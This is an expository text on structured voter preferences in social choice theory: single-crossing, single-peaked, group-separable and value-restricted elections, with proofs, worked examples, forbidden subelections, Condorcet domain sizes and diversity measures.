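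The order of the voters is also much more definite than an axis, because once we merge identical votes, only one order and its reverse work. We can prove this using the swap distance. Suppose voter j stands between voters i and k in a single-crossing order. Every pair of candidates on which i and k disagree changes places exactly once, either between i and j or between j and k, so the distance from i to k is the sum of the other two distances. It follows that the two voters at the ends of the line are further apart than any other two, and that distances from either end increase along the line. Every single-crossing order must therefore have these two voters at its ends and the rest sorted by their distance from one end, which leaves only one order and its reverse.

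A single vote, by contrast, fits 2^(m−1) different axes. The near-uniqueness of the voter order also helps an algorithm that has to find it.

### Neither condition implies the other

The three votes in the tax example are a b c, c a b and c b a, where a, b and c are the rates from low to high. These votes are single-crossing but not single-peaked.

The votes a b c d, a b d c, b a c d and b a d c, cast by voters 1 to 4, are single-peaked but not single-crossing. They are single-peaked on the axis c, b, a, d because every voter ranks a and b in the first two places, followed by c and d, the two ends of the axis. In a single-crossing order of the voters, the two who prefer a to b would have to fill one half and the two who prefer b to a the other half. The same applies to c and d. But the first pair of candidates requires voters 1 and 2 to share a half, while the second requires voters 1 and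 3 to share one, so no order of the four voters satisfies both.

In this example, we cannot infer a voter's preference between c and d from her preference between a and b. Single-peaked preferences can be independent in this way, but single-crossing preferences cannot, because there must be one order of the voters along which the preference on each pair switches at most once.

### Elections with both structures

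The tax example can be single-crossing without being single-peaked only because no voter ranks the 40% rate first. If every candidate in a single-crossing election is ranked first by at least one voter, the election is also single-peaked, and the first voter's ranking is an axis.

Suppose, to the contrary, that some voter j has a valley on that axis. Then the first voter ranks some candidates a, b and c in that order, while j ranks both a and c above b. Some voter i ranks b first.

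- On b and c, the first voter and voter i both prefer b, and voter j prefers c. So j cannot stand between them, and i must come before j.
- On a and b, the first voter and voter j both prefer a, and voter i prefers b. So i cannot stand between them, and i must come after j.

Voter i cannot do both, so there is no valley.

Computer scientists call an election *narcissistic* when every candidate is somebody's favourite, as happens when the candidates themselves vote and each ranks herself first. An election can be single-peaked and single-crossing without being narcissistic. For example, the votes a b c and c b a have both properties, but b is nobody's favourite. Adding a voter with the ranking b a c between these two would make the election narcissistic and preserve both properties.

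Elkind, Faliszewski and Skowron (2014), in *A Characterization of the Single-Peaked Single-Crossing Domain*, proved that this is always possible. An election is both single-peaked and single-crossing exactly when it results from deleting voters from a narcissistic single-crossing election. One direction follows from the proof above, since deleting voters preserves both conditions. For the other direction, they add a new first voter whose ranking is one of the election's axes. If the result is not single-crossing, they swap the two outer ends of the axis, which gives another valid axis, and try again. They need at most m such swaps. They then add further voters until every candidate is some voter's first choice.

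The theorem also applies to elections in which some people have yet to vote. If new voters may join a single-crossing election as long as it remains single-crossing, then every candidate can still become the Condorcet winner exactly when the election is also single-peaked. In the tax example, the 40% rate cannot become the Condorcet winner because nobody can rank it first. Anyone who preferred it to 70% would have to come before the middle earner in the voter order, and anyone who preferred it to 10% would have to come after her.

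### Voters and candidates on one line

A still stricter condition is that voters and candidates can be placed on the same line so that each voter ranks the candidates by distance, nearest first. Such elections are called *one-dimensional Euclidean*. The psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced this model in 1950. An example is villagers along a road who each want a bus stop as close to home as possible.

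An election is both single-peaked and single-crossing if voters and candidates have positions on a line and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. For any two candidates, voters to the left of their midpoint prefer the left candidate, and voters to the right prefer the right one. Support therefore switches at most once as we go through the voters from left to right, which makes the election single-crossing. It is single-peaked because, for every t, a voter's t nearest candidates form an interval in the left-to-right order of the candidates.

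Having both structures is not enough to guarantee suitable positions, however. Consider these three votes:

| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|
| b | d | d |
| c | c | c |
| d | b | e |
| e | e | f |
| a | a | b |
| f | f | a |

They are single-crossing in the order shown and single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, d, e, f. No other axis fits except the reverse, so any positions on a line must follow this order. If the letters also stand for the candidates' positions, from left to right, the votes impose three requirements:

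- Voter 1 prefers e to a and b to c. She is to the right of the midpoint of a and e, and to the left of the midpoint of b and c, so a + e < b + c.
- Voter 2 prefers d to c and a to f, so c + d < a + f.
- Voter 3 prefers f to b and d to e, so b + f < d + e.

Adding the three inequalities gives a + b + c + d + e + f on both sides, and a number cannot be smaller than itself. This argument comes from Elkind and colleagues, who note that there is no such example with two voters and six candidates, or with three voters and five candidates. An earlier example by Elkind, Faliszewski and Skowron had six voters and 17 candidates.

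The orders of voters and candidates only determine who stands to the left of whom. Positions on a line must also make all the distances consistent with one another, which is impossible here. Every election with n voters has suitable positions in a space of n dimensions, so the Euclidean condition only restricts votes when the number of dimensions is small.

### Strategyproof rules

If the voters' order depends on something officials can observe, such as income, and the number of voters is odd, officials can use a simple strategyproof rule that elects the favourite of the voter with the median income. She has no reason to lie, and nobody else can change which voter has the median income by submitting a false vote.

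Saporiti studied the harder case, in which officials see only the votes. He fixed a list of allowed votes that is single-crossing and *maximal*, meaning that adding any other vote would break the condition. Each voter may submit any vote on the list. The last vote on such a list reverses the first, and the first gives a left-to-right order of the candidates.

For single-peaked votes, Moulin's strategyproof rules elect the median of the n reported favourites and n − 1 fixed points, which can be anywhere on the axis. Saporiti proved that, for single-crossing votes, the same formula gives all the strategyproof rules that treat voters alike and elect any candidate who is everyone's favourite. However, every fixed point must then be a candidate whom at least one vote on the list ranks first.

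His example shows why the restriction is needed. The list contains a b c, a c b, c a b and c b a, so b is never first. Three voters submit a b c, a c b and c b a, and the fixed points are b and c. The voters' top choices and the fixed points, in order, are a, a, b, c, c, so the median, b, wins. The second voter ranks b last. If she submits c b a, the values become a, b, c, c, c, and c wins, which is better for her.

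When every fixed point is somebody's possible favourite, a voter cannot gain from such a lie. The winner x is then the favourite in some vote V on the list. A voter whose own favourite is to the right of x is already pulling the median to the right as much as she can, so a lie can only leave it in place or move it left, to some candidate y. Her vote is to the right of V on the list, because she ranks her own favourite above x and V does not. V ranks x above y, and so does every vote to the right of V, including hers, so she would be worse off if y won. The same argument with left and right exchanged covers the other voters.

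This argument uses V, whereas the corresponding argument for single-peaked votes uses the shape of the voter's own preferences. The two conditions are still related. Saporiti showed that if we delete every candidate who can never win under one of his rules, the votes on the list become single-peaked. In the example, removing b leaves only a and c.

The description is complete only if the list is maximal. Suppose there are two voters and the only allowed votes are a b c and its reverse, c b a. A rule that elects the voters' shared favourite if they agree, and b if they disagree, is strategyproof, although b is nobody's favourite. If the voters disagree and one of them lies, her least preferred candidate wins.

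Officials may not know the list, and a voter may submit a ranking that is not on it. Saporiti considers it undemocratic to reject such a ballot. He proved that his rules don't need to, because nobody can gain by submitting a false ranking, on the list or not, as long as the voters' true preferences are on the list. Officials still need the order of the candidates to find a median. They also need to know which candidates can be favourites, unless they use the ordinary median, whose fixed points all lie at the two ends of the order. The candidates at these ends are always the favourites of the first and last votes on the list.

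## What are group-separable preferences, and why do they also prevent cycles?

Single-peakedness arranges the candidates in a line, and the single-crossing condition arranges the voters in a line. Group separability divides the candidates into groups, and those groups into smaller groups. The economist Ken-ichi Inada introduced it in two papers, in 1964 and 1969. An election is *group-separable* if every set of two or more candidates can be split into two groups such that each voter ranks everyone in one group above everyone in the other. The split must be the same for all voters, but they may disagree about which group is better.

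Elkind and colleagues illustrate the definition with four voters who rank six cities:

| Voter | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Austin | Calgary | Bergen | Nice | Madrid | Lisbon |
| 2 | Nice | Madrid | Lisbon | Bergen | Austin | Calgary |
| 3 | Calgary | Austin | Nice | Madrid | Lisbon | Bergen |
| 4 | Bergen | Lisbon | Madrid | Nice | Calgary | Austin |

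Voters 1 and 3 rank both North American cities above the four European ones, and voters 2 and 4 rank them below. Within Europe, each voter ranks Bergen either above or below all three southern cities. Among those three, each voter ranks Nice either above or below both Madrid and Lisbon.

The definition applies to every set of candidates, not just the full set. Suppose we add a candidate d to the three-voter Condorcet cycle and every voter ranks d first. The full set splits into d and the rest, but a, b and c can't be split further. Three candidates can only split into one and two, and no voter can rank the single candidate between the other two. In the cycle, each of a, b and c is ranked in the middle by one voter, so none of them can be the single candidate.

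With three candidates, then, an election is group-separable exactly when some candidate is in the middle of nobody's vote. With three voters, this holds for 168 of the 216 elections, as many as are single-peaked, but not for the same ones. Suppose three voters rank the tax rates 10%, 20% and 30% in these orders:

- 10%, 20%, 30%
- 20%, 10%, 30%
- 20%, 30%, 10%

These votes are both single-peaked and single-crossing, but they are not group-separable, because each rate is ranked in the middle once. The city election is group-separable but neither single-peaked nor single-crossing. It is not single-peaked because four different cities come last, and only the two cities at the ends of an axis could. It is not single-crossing because the choice between Austin and Calgary would put voters 1 and 2 in one half of the line of voters, while the choice between the continents would put voters 1 and 3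 in that same half. Group separability suits options that differ in kind, and it often fails when they differ only in amount.

### The tree behind the votes

Splitting the full set of candidates into two groups, then splitting each group in turn until only single candidates remain, produces a tree. Inada discussed such trees in 1964, and Alexander Karpov used them in 2019 to characterise group-separable elections. *Nearly Group-Separable Elections* (Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues, 2026) defines group-separable elections using these trees.

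Take four candidates a, b, c and d. The root of the tree has two branches. The left branch leads to a node that carries a and b, and the right branch leads to a node that carries c and d. We may flip any of the three nodes, which swaps its two branches, and then read the candidates from left to right. Without any flip we read a b c d. Flipping the right-hand node gives a b d c, and flipping the root gives c d a b. The tree generates eight votes in all:

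- a b c d, b a c d, a b d c and b a d c
- c d a b, c d b a, d c a b and d c b a

An election is group-separable exactly when all its votes fit one such tree. If the election is group-separable, the repeated splitting described above produces the tree. Conversely, if all votes fit a tree, any set of two or more candidates can be split as Inada requires. The split occurs at the lowest node that has the whole set below it. The set is divided between that node's two branches, and each voter ranks everyone in one branch above everyone in the other.

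Several trees can fit the same votes. There are 15 trees for four candidates, and any single vote fits five of them. The reverse of that vote adds no information because it fits the same five trees, since flipping every node reverses the reading order. For single-peaked votes, by contrast, two opposite votes determine the axis up to its direction.

### Clone sets and the clone decomposition tree

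A *clone set* is a set of candidates who stand next to one another in every vote, in any internal order. One reason to study clones is that a party might try to change the outcome of an election by running near-copies of a candidate. Faliszewski, Karpov and Obraztsova (2020), in *The Complexity of Election Problems with Group-Separable Preferences*, give an example with drinks:

| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
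|---|---|---|
| coffee | green tea | soda |
| black tea | black tea | juice |
| green tea | coffee | black tea |
| soda | juice | green tea |
| juice | soda | coffee |

Here the clone sets are the two cold drinks, the two teas, the three hot drinks, each single drink and the full set, though some definitions exclude single drinks and the full set. Every group in a tree that fits the votes is a clone set, because flipping a node keeps the members of each group next to each other in the ranking.

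Elections without any special structure have clone sets too. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2018), in *Clone Structures in Voters' Preferences*, showed that two patterns are enough to describe them all:

- If there is only one vote, every run of consecutive candidates is a clone set. This gives m(m + 1)/2 clone sets, the largest possible number. They call the pattern a "string of sausages".
- If m voters go through the same circular order from m different starting points, as in the Condorcet cycle, only the single candidates and the full set are clone sets. This is a "fat sausage".

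We can build the clone sets of any election by nesting these patterns inside one another. Three voters are enough to produce any such nesting. The *clone decomposition tree* records the nesting. At a Q node, which represents a string, every vote lists the branches in one fixed order or its reverse. At a P node, which represents a fat sausage, the branches may come in any order. Each election has only one such tree, apart from these rearrangements, and an algorithm can compute it in polynomial time.

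Karpov proved that an election is group-separable exactly when its clone decomposition tree has no P-nodes. At a Q-node, every voter ranks the first branch either above or below all the others, so we can split it off and repeat with what remains. A P-node has at least three branches, and its candidates cannot be split into two clone sets. The tree of the Condorcet cycle is a single P-node with three leaves, so the cycle is not group-separable.

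A Q-node may have more than two branches. For instance, the votes a b c and c b a produce one Q-node with three leaves. Two binary trees fit these votes, one that splits off candidate a first and one that splits off candidate c first.

### Deciding group by group

If the number of voters is odd, a majority ranks one of the two groups at the root of the tree above the other, so every candidate in the first group beats every candidate in the second. Any majority cycle must then lie inside one group, because a cycle containing candidates from both would need someone in the second group to beat someone in the first. The same argument applies each time a group splits, until only single candidates remain, so there is no cycle.

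The proof also gives a quick way to find the majority ranking, by putting the branch the majority prefers first at each node. In the drinks election, two of the three voters prefer hot drinks to cold ones, two prefer the teas to coffee, two prefer black tea to green, and two prefer soda to juice. The majority ranking is therefore black tea, green tea, coffee, soda, juice, which no voter holds. Black tea is the Condorcet winner although it is nobody's favourite. This shows that a group-separable election need not have a representative voter, but its majority ranking always fits the tree.

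Four majority decisions settled all ten pairs of the five drinks. One decision per split is enough because all candidates in one branch have the same margin against every candidate in the other. With m candidates the tree has m − 1 splits, so 20 candidates need 19 decisions instead of 190.

Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko suggest voting in stages when the candidates have such a hierarchy. The three voters could first choose between hot and cold, then between tea and coffee, and finally between the two teas. A voter whose preferences fit the tree has no reason to lie at any stage, because she prefers every drink in one group to every drink in the other. A voter who likes juice best and soda least, with the hot drinks in between, does not fit the tree. Her better choice in the first vote depends on which cold drink would win, and she doesn't know that yet.

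### What ties do when the number of voters is even

With an even number of voters, the vote at a split can be tied. We find the weak Condorcet winners by following the majority's branch at each node, or both branches if there is a tie. In the city election, the vote is tied two to two between the continents, between Austin and Calgary, and between Bergen and the southern cities. Nice beats the two Iberian cities three to one. The weak Condorcet winners are therefore Austin, Calgary, Bergen and Nice.

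At least one weak Condorcet winner always exists, and if we delete that candidate, the remaining candidates also have one. Elkind and colleagues conclude that the weak majority relation, which places a candidate above every rival it beats or ties, is transitive. This is correct for an odd number of voters but not for an even number. Suppose two voters cast the votes a b c and b c a. These votes are group-separable because each voter ranks a either above both b and c or below both. Candidate c ties with a, and a ties with b, so transitivity would require c to at least tie with b, but both voters rank b above c. The city election is also a counterexample, since Lisbon ties with Bergen and Bergen ties with Nice, but Nice beats Lisbon.

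Removing weak winners one at a time produces an order in which no candidate loses to anyone further down. In the example with two voters, this order is b, a, c. The ties still aren't transitive, because b ties with a and a ties with c, but b beats c.

Strict victories are transitive for any number of voters. Suppose x beats y and y beats z. In the tree, one of the three splits off from the other two and has the same margin against both:

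- If x splits off, it beats z by the same margin as it beats y.
- If z splits off, it loses to x by the same margin as it loses to y.
- If y splits off, it cannot lose to x and beat z, so this case is impossible.

In both cases x beats z, so a group-separable election never has a cycle of strict victories, even when some contests end in a tie.

### How many different votes fit one tree

Each split turns one group into two, so it takes m − 1 splits to get from the full set to m single candidates. Each of the m − 1 nodes is either flipped or not, which gives 2^(m−1) combinations. These all give different votes, because two combinations that differ at a node put candidates from its two branches in opposite order. A group-separable election therefore has at most 2^(m−1) different votes, and every tree allows this many. The maximum for single-peaked votes is the same.

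Among the votes allowed by the tree that pairs a with b and c with d, each candidate comes first in two and last in two, whereas on a single-peaked axis with four candidates, the inner two come first more often than the outer two.

The full list of votes that fit a tree has two of the three properties in Puppe's theorem about the single-peaked domain. With three or more candidates it lacks the third, because you cannot always get from one vote on the list to another by swapping adjacent candidates without leaving the list. In the four-candidate example, flipping the root takes four swaps, and votes along the way, such as a c b d, do not fit the tree.

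### One candidate at a time, or half against half

Trees with the same number of candidates can have very different shapes. In a *caterpillar* tree, every node has at least one branch that is a single candidate, so candidates split off one at a time. In a *balanced* tree, each node divides its candidates as evenly as possible. With 16 candidates, the longest path from the root to a leaf has 15 steps in a caterpillar tree and four in a balanced tree. *Nearly Group-Separable Elections* calls a tree balanced only when every leaf is equally far from the root, so the number of candidates must be a power of two. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (Szufa, Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2025) also allows an incomplete bottom level.

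For four candidates, 12 of the 15 trees are caterpillars and three are balanced. The caterpillar that splits off a, then b, and then separates c from d generates these eight votes:

- a b c d, a b d c, a c d b and a d c b
- b c d a, b d c a, c d b a and d c b a

Candidate a is first in half of these votes and last in the other half. Once we delete a, the same is true of b.

In *Explaining Preferences by Multiple Patterns in Voters' Behavior*, Kraiczy and Elkind (2022) describe these votes in another way. If the candidates are numbered in the order in which they split off, each voter divides them into an upper and a lower part, then ranks the upper part in increasing order and the lower part in decreasing order.

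This would fit a society that agrees on which options arouse the strongest feelings but not on whether those feelings are good or bad. Suppose the options, from strongest feelings to weakest, are durian, oysters, liver and rice. Someone who likes durian and liver but can't stand oysters would rank them durian, liver, rice, oysters. The majority decision then amounts to a separate vote on each dish, in the same order. If 51 of 101 people love durian and the other 50 hate it, durian is the Condorcet winner, although 50 people rank it last.

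A balanced tree would describe people who judge options by broad categories first and finer differences later, for instance by party, then wing of the party, then person. No single candidate is more divisive than the others. When the number of candidates is a power of two, each comes first in the same number of votes that fit the tree. The city tree falls between the two shapes, because the continents divide the cities into groups of two and four, and then the European cities split off one by one.

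Deleting candidates from a caterpillar always leaves a caterpillar, but a balanced tree may lose its balance. The resulting shape can depend on which candidates are deleted. Removing coffee from the drinks tree leaves a balanced tree, with the two teas on one side and the two cold drinks on the other. Removing soda instead leaves a caterpillar, in which juice splits off first and then coffee.

The two shapes also differ in how far a random vote is from fitting them. With four candidates, a random vote is on average 0.83 swaps from the nearest vote that fits a given caterpillar, exactly 1 swap for a balanced tree, and 1.08 for a single-peaked axis. *Nearly Group-Separable Elections* cites results that caterpillars are also the closest to random votes when there are more candidates.

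## Which patterns of votes does each condition forbid, and how much variety does it leave?

Single-peaked, single-crossing and group-separable elections all avoid majority cycles for the same reason. None of them can contain three votes that rank some three candidates a, b and c in the Condorcet cycle's orders, a b c, b c a and c a b. The economist Amartya Sen defined a condition based on this shared property in 1966.

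### Value restriction

An election is *value-restricted* if every triple of candidates includes one who is never ranked first, never ranked in the middle or never ranked last among the three. The excluded position can differ between triples. For example, a may never come first among a, b and c, while c may never come last among b, c and d.

An election is value-restricted exactly when it does not contain the three-voter cycle. The six possible rankings of a, b and c form two cycles:

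- a b c, b c a and c a b
- a c b, c b a and b a c

In each cycle, every candidate takes every position once, so if all three votes of a cycle occur, the triple breaks the condition. Otherwise, at least one vote is missing from each cycle. Two rankings from different cycles always agree in exactly one position. For example, only a b c and a c b have a first, so if both are missing, a is never first. The other eight ways to pick one missing vote from each cycle give the other eight possible restrictions.

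With an odd number of voters, the majority relation of a value-restricted election is transitive. If majorities preferred a to b, b to c and c to a, any two of these majorities would share a voter. A voter in the first two would rank a b c, and voters in the other two overlaps would rank b c a and c a b. Value restriction forbids these three votes from occurring together. With an even number of voters, the same argument still works when one of the three groups is only half the voters, so strict majority victories are transitive and there is always a weak Condorcet winner.

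### Why no weaker condition will do

Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik showed in 1969 that no weaker condition on a list of allowed votes guarantees transitive majorities. If the list contains the three votes of a cycle, some elections with votes from the list produce a majority cycle. For example, if 50 voters vote a b c, 50 vote b c a and one votes c a b, then a beats b by 51 to 50, b beats c by 100 to 1, and c beats a by 51 to 50. The same construction works for every odd number of voters from three upwards.

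The same limit applies to hereditary conditions. A hereditary condition that allows an election containing the cycle also allows the cycle alone, which has no Condorcet winner.

A single election, however, can have a transitive majority relation without being value-restricted. This happens when enough voters share one ranking to prevent a majority cycle, as in the earlier example with three votes a b c, one vote b c a and one vote c a b.

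### Are the stricter conditions redundant?

Value restriction admits more elections than single-peakedness and gives the same guarantee of a transitive majority, so some researchers have concluded that the stricter conditions are of little interest. Elkind and colleagues agree if the only aim is to escape the theorems of Arrow and of Gibbard and Satterthwaite, but argue that value restriction imposes too little structure for other purposes, such as electing a committee under a rule that is hard to compute.

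Value restriction applies to each triple of candidates separately and does not combine the triples into one axis, one order of voters or one tree. It therefore provides no median voter and no split of the candidates that would let a majority decide group by group.

There are also reasons to expect the stricter conditions to hold. If a committee is going to vote on a tax rate, for example, we can guess in advance that the votes will be single-peaked. It is harder to see why votes over 20 candidates would satisfy value restriction on all 1,140 triples unless they had some underlying structure of this kind.

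### Never first, never in the middle, never last

Three stronger versions of value restriction require the same kind of restriction in every triple. An election is *best-restricted* if every triple has a candidate whom no voter ranks first among the three, *medium-restricted* if every triple has one whom no voter ranks in the middle, and *worst-restricted* if every triple has one whom no voter ranks last. Arrow's weaker form of single-peakedness is the same as worst restriction.

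Every single-peaked election is worst-restricted, every single-caved election is best-restricted, and every group-separable election is medium-restricted. A single-crossing election can be worst-restricted on some triples of candidates and best-restricted on others. If the first voter in the order ranks three candidates a b c, each pair can swap order at most once along the line of voters. Later votes that differ from a b c must therefore all come from b a c, b c a and c b a, in which case b is never last, or all from a c b, c a b and c b a, in which case b is never first.

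None of the converses holds. Ken-ichi Inada claimed in 1964 that medium restriction was equivalent to group separability, and corrected this in 1969. *A characterization of the single-peaked domain* (Ballester and Haeringer, 2010) identified exactly which further conditions are needed, for both group-separable and single-peaked elections.

### The forbidden subelections

A *forbidden subelection* is a small pattern of votes that cannot occur in an election with a given structure. Ballester and Haeringer proved that two such patterns are enough to characterise single-peaked elections, and another two to characterise group-separable ones. Robert Bredereck, Jiehua Chen and Gerhard Woeginger did the same for single-crossing elections in 2013.

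| Condition | Pattern with three voters | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | Each of three candidates is last among the three in one vote | Two voters: one ranks a and d above b, and b above c; the other ranks c and d above b, and b above a |
| Group-separable | Each of three candidates is in the middle of the three in one vote | Two voters: a b c d and c a d b |
| Single-crossing | For three pairs of candidates, each voter disagrees with both others on a different pair | Four voters: every combination of preferences on two pairs occurs |

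The two-voter pattern that single-peakedness forbids can arise when voters agree about a candidate's quality. Suppose the candidates are a left-winger L, a right-winger R and two centrists, b and d, and everybody considers d more honest than b. A left-wing voter ranks them L d b R, and a right-wing voter ranks them R d b L. As in the earlier example of votes that satisfy Arrow's condition but are not single-peaked, d would have to be next to both ends of the axis, L and R, which leaves no place for b.

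For group separability, the four candidates must split into two groups such that both voters rank one group entirely above the other. The vote a b c d allows three splits, which come after its first, second or third candidate:

- a from b, c and d
- a and b from c and d
- a, b and c from d

The vote c a d b allows these three:

- c from a, b and d
- a and c from b and d
- a, c and d from b

No split is on both lists, so the two votes fit no tree, but they are single-peaked on the axis b, a, c, d. The votes L d b R and R d b L are not single-peaked, but they are group-separable because we can split off L, then R, and then separate b from d.

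Any two votes are single-crossing, so the forbidden patterns for that condition need at least three voters. In the three-voter pattern, each voter disagrees with both of the others on some pair of candidates, so no voter can stand between the other two. The three pairs may share candidates. For example, in the Condorcet cycle, voter 1 alone prefers a to c, voter 2 alone prefers b to a, and voter 3 alone prefers c to b. The votes a b c d, a b d c, b a c d and b a d c, the earlier example of single-peaked votes that are not single-crossing, form the four-voter pattern.

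There are five forbidden subelections for single-peaked elections and 30 for single-crossing ones, if they are written as complete rankings and those that differ only in the names of voters and candidates are counted as the same.

To prove that every election without their patterns is single-peaked, Ballester and Haeringer build an axis from the outside in. Voters rank at most two different candidates last, since three would create the three-voter pattern. These candidates go at the ends of the axis, and the procedure repeats with the rest. If a candidate fits on neither side, two of the voters form the two-voter pattern. Every election that is not single-peaked therefore contains a violation among either three voters and three candidates or two voters and four candidates.

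### Which conditions have such a list

Lackner and Lackner (2015), in *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences*, proved that forbidden subelections can characterise a condition exactly when it is hereditary, meaning that it still holds after voters or candidates are deleted. If a condition is hereditary, we can characterise it by forbidding every election that violates it. Conversely, any condition defined by forbidden subelections is hereditary, because deleting voters or candidates cannot create a forbidden pattern. Having a Condorcet winner and being single-peaked on a tree are not hereditary, so no list of forbidden subelections describes either condition.

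A hereditary condition may still need infinitely many forbidden patterns. Elkind and colleagues report that Chen, Kirk Pruhs and Woeginger proved this for one-dimensional Euclidean elections, in which voters rank candidates by their distance on a line. Their construction has n voters and n pairs of candidates. The first vote forces the candidates in pair 1 to be closer together than those in pair 2, the next vote does the same for pairs 2 and 3, and so on until the last vote forces pair n to be closer together than pair 1. No positions on the line satisfy all these requirements, but suitable positions exist if any one voter is removed. Each size of the construction is therefore a separate minimal forbidden pattern, so no finite list is enough.

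When a condition's list of forbidden patterns is finite, a computer can test an election in polynomial time by checking every small group of voters and candidates against the list. The corresponding condition in two or more dimensions also has no finite list, and testing an election for it is NP-hard.

### How long can a cycle-free list be?

A *Condorcet domain* is a list of allowed votes that gives a transitive majority relation for every odd number of voters. According to *An orderly algorithm for generation of Condorcet Domains* (2025), an early conjecture by Johnson held that no such list could be longer than the single-peaked one, which has 2^(m−1) votes.

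The conjecture fails with four candidates. Peter Fishburn's *alternating scheme* numbers the candidates and looks at the middle number in each triple. If it is even, that candidate may never be last of the three, and if it is odd, never first. For the candidates a, b, c and d, numbered in that order, nine votes remain:

- a b c d, a b d c, b a c d, b a d c and b d a c
- b d c a, d b a c, d b c a and d c b a

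The table compares the largest possible lists with those that fit a single structure:

| Candidates | All rankings | Largest Condorcet domain | Single-peaked or group-separable | Single-crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 120 | 20 | 16 | 11 |
| 6 | 720 | 45 | 32 | 16 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 100 | 64 | 22 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 224 | 128 | 29 |

Fishburn settled the maximum number of votes for five and six candidates, but the values for seven and eight were still open in 2022. Akello-Egwell, Leedham-Green and colleagues (2023), in *Condorcet Domains of Degree at most Seven*, used a supercomputer to find every list for up to seven candidates to which no vote can be added. Leedham-Green, Markström and Riis (2023), in *The Largest Condorcet Domain on 8 Alternatives*, established the value for eight and showed that eight is the smallest number of candidates for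 which Fishburn's scheme does not give the maximum. The maximum for seven is therefore the scheme's 100 votes.

Their algorithm starts from all rankings and goes through the triples of candidates, choosing one restriction for each. Because we can rename the candidates, it only has to consider lists that contain the vote 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8, which leaves six possible restrictions per triple. Eight candidates have 56 triples, so there are 6⁵⁶ combinations, a number with 44 digits. The algorithm avoids most of them by skipping triples that earlier choices have restricted and abandoning branches that can only lead to duplicates or to lists that could be extended.

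With eight candidates, the longest list has 224 votes, two more than Fishburn's list, and it is unique up to renaming the candidates. In 54 of the 56 triples of candidates, either the lowest-numbered of the three is never ranked last among them or the highest-numbered is never ranked first. Leedham-Green and colleagues compare this pattern to seeding in a tournament.

By Puppe's theorem, these lists with more than 2^(m−1) votes must each lack at least one of three properties: every candidate comes first in some vote, two votes are opposite, and single swaps connect all the votes. In the nine-vote list above, c never comes first. The 224-vote list contains no two opposite votes, and only four of the eight candidates ever come first.

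### How varied are the allowed votes?

The number of votes on a list is a poor guide to how varied they are, because they may all be similar. *Outer Diversity of Structured Domains* (Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the average swap distance from a ranking to the nearest vote on the list, taken over all possible rankings. Dividing this average by the largest possible distance between two votes gives D, and the *outer diversity* of the list is 1 − 2D. It is 0 for a list with a single vote and 1 for a list of all rankings.

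For eight candidates, where two votes can be at most 28 swaps apart, they found these values:

| Allowed votes | Number of votes | Average distance in swaps | Outer diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote and its reverse | 2 | 10.8 | 0.232 |
| Single-crossing (average of ten random lists) | 29 | 8.8 | 0.368 |
| Single-peaked | 128 | 8.0 | 0.432 |
| Largest Condorcet domain | 224 | 7.9 | 0.435 |
| Group-separable, balanced tree | 128 | 7.2 | 0.486 |
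| Group-separable, caterpillar tree | 128 | 5.4 | 0.613 |

The largest Condorcet domain has 96 more votes than the single-peaked list, but its average distance from a random vote is almost the same, so admitting more votes is a weaker reason to prefer value restriction. The caterpillar list does much better with 128 votes. It scores slightly higher than the 512 votes that are single-peaked on a circle, which score 0.608 and don't rule out majority cycles.

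Caterpillars have high outer diversity because any vote can be turned into an allowed one with relatively few swaps. If the candidates are numbered in the order in which they split off, a vote fits the caterpillar when its numbers rise and then fall. Sorting the top half of a vote in rising order and the bottom half in falling order therefore always gives an allowed vote. For an even number of candidates m, this takes m(m − 2)/8 swaps on average for a random vote. That is less than a quarter of the largest possible distance, so the outer diversity is always above one half. With eight candidates the average is six swaps, and the nearest allowed vote is often closer still. For single-peaked votes, outer diversity was only about 0.039 with 1,000 candidates.

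Group-separable lists also cover the possible rankings evenly. If every random voter switches to the nearest allowed vote, each vote on a group-separable list receives the same share of voters, because flipping nodes of the tree turns any vote on the list into any other without changing the distances. On a single-peaked list, the axis and its reverse receive the most voters, and most of the votes in between receive few.

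In an earlier paper, *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores*, Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues (2025) looked at the distances among the allowed votes. For each k from one to eight, they searched for the k rankings that best represent a list, those with the smallest total swap distance from each vote to its nearest representative. A list is varied if even several representatives leave many votes far away. For eight candidates, the caterpillar list was again the most varied, followed by the balanced, single-peaked and single-crossing lists.

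Both measures give higher scores to lists that are spread more widely over the possible rankings. That spread matters when we know nothing about the voters. If they judge the candidates along one line, the single-peaked list's low score is not a drawback, because the list leaves out only rankings that nobody holds.

### How often do random votes have a structure?

Under *impartial culture*, every voter picks one of the m! rankings uniformly at random, independently of the others. Lackner and Lackner calculated how often such an election is single-peaked on some axis:

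| Voters | 3 candidates | 4 candidates | 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 83% | 58% |
| 5 | 38% | 5% | under 0.26% |
| 10 | 5% | 0.02% | under 0.00002% |

The upper limits in the last column come from counting the elections that fit each axis. An axis and its reverse fit the same votes, so there are m!/2 different axes to consider. Each fits 2^(m−1) votes, from which n voters can form 2^((m−1)n) elections. At most (m!/2) × 2^((m−1)n) of the (m!)ⁿ possible elections are therefore single-peaked. Elections that fit several axes are counted more than once, but this matters less as the number of voters grows, since a large single-peaked election almost always contains two opposite votes, which fix the axis.

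The same reasoning applies to group-separable elections, with trees in place of axes. Five candidates have 105 trees, each of which fits 16 votes, so the probability that five random votes are group-separable is below 0.45%. With only two voters, group separability is more common than single-peakedness. For any first vote over four candidates, 22 of the 24 possible second votes form a group-separable election with it, and 20 form a single-peaked one.

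Lackner and Lackner also proved, more generally, that any condition that forbids at least one two-voter pattern is very rare among random elections with many candidates. Once the first vote is fixed, no other vote may form the pattern with it. A theorem of Adam Marcus and Gábor Tardos about permutations implies that at most cᵐ rankings of the m candidates meet this requirement, where the constant c depends only on the pattern. The total number of rankings, m!, grows faster than cᵐ for any constant c.

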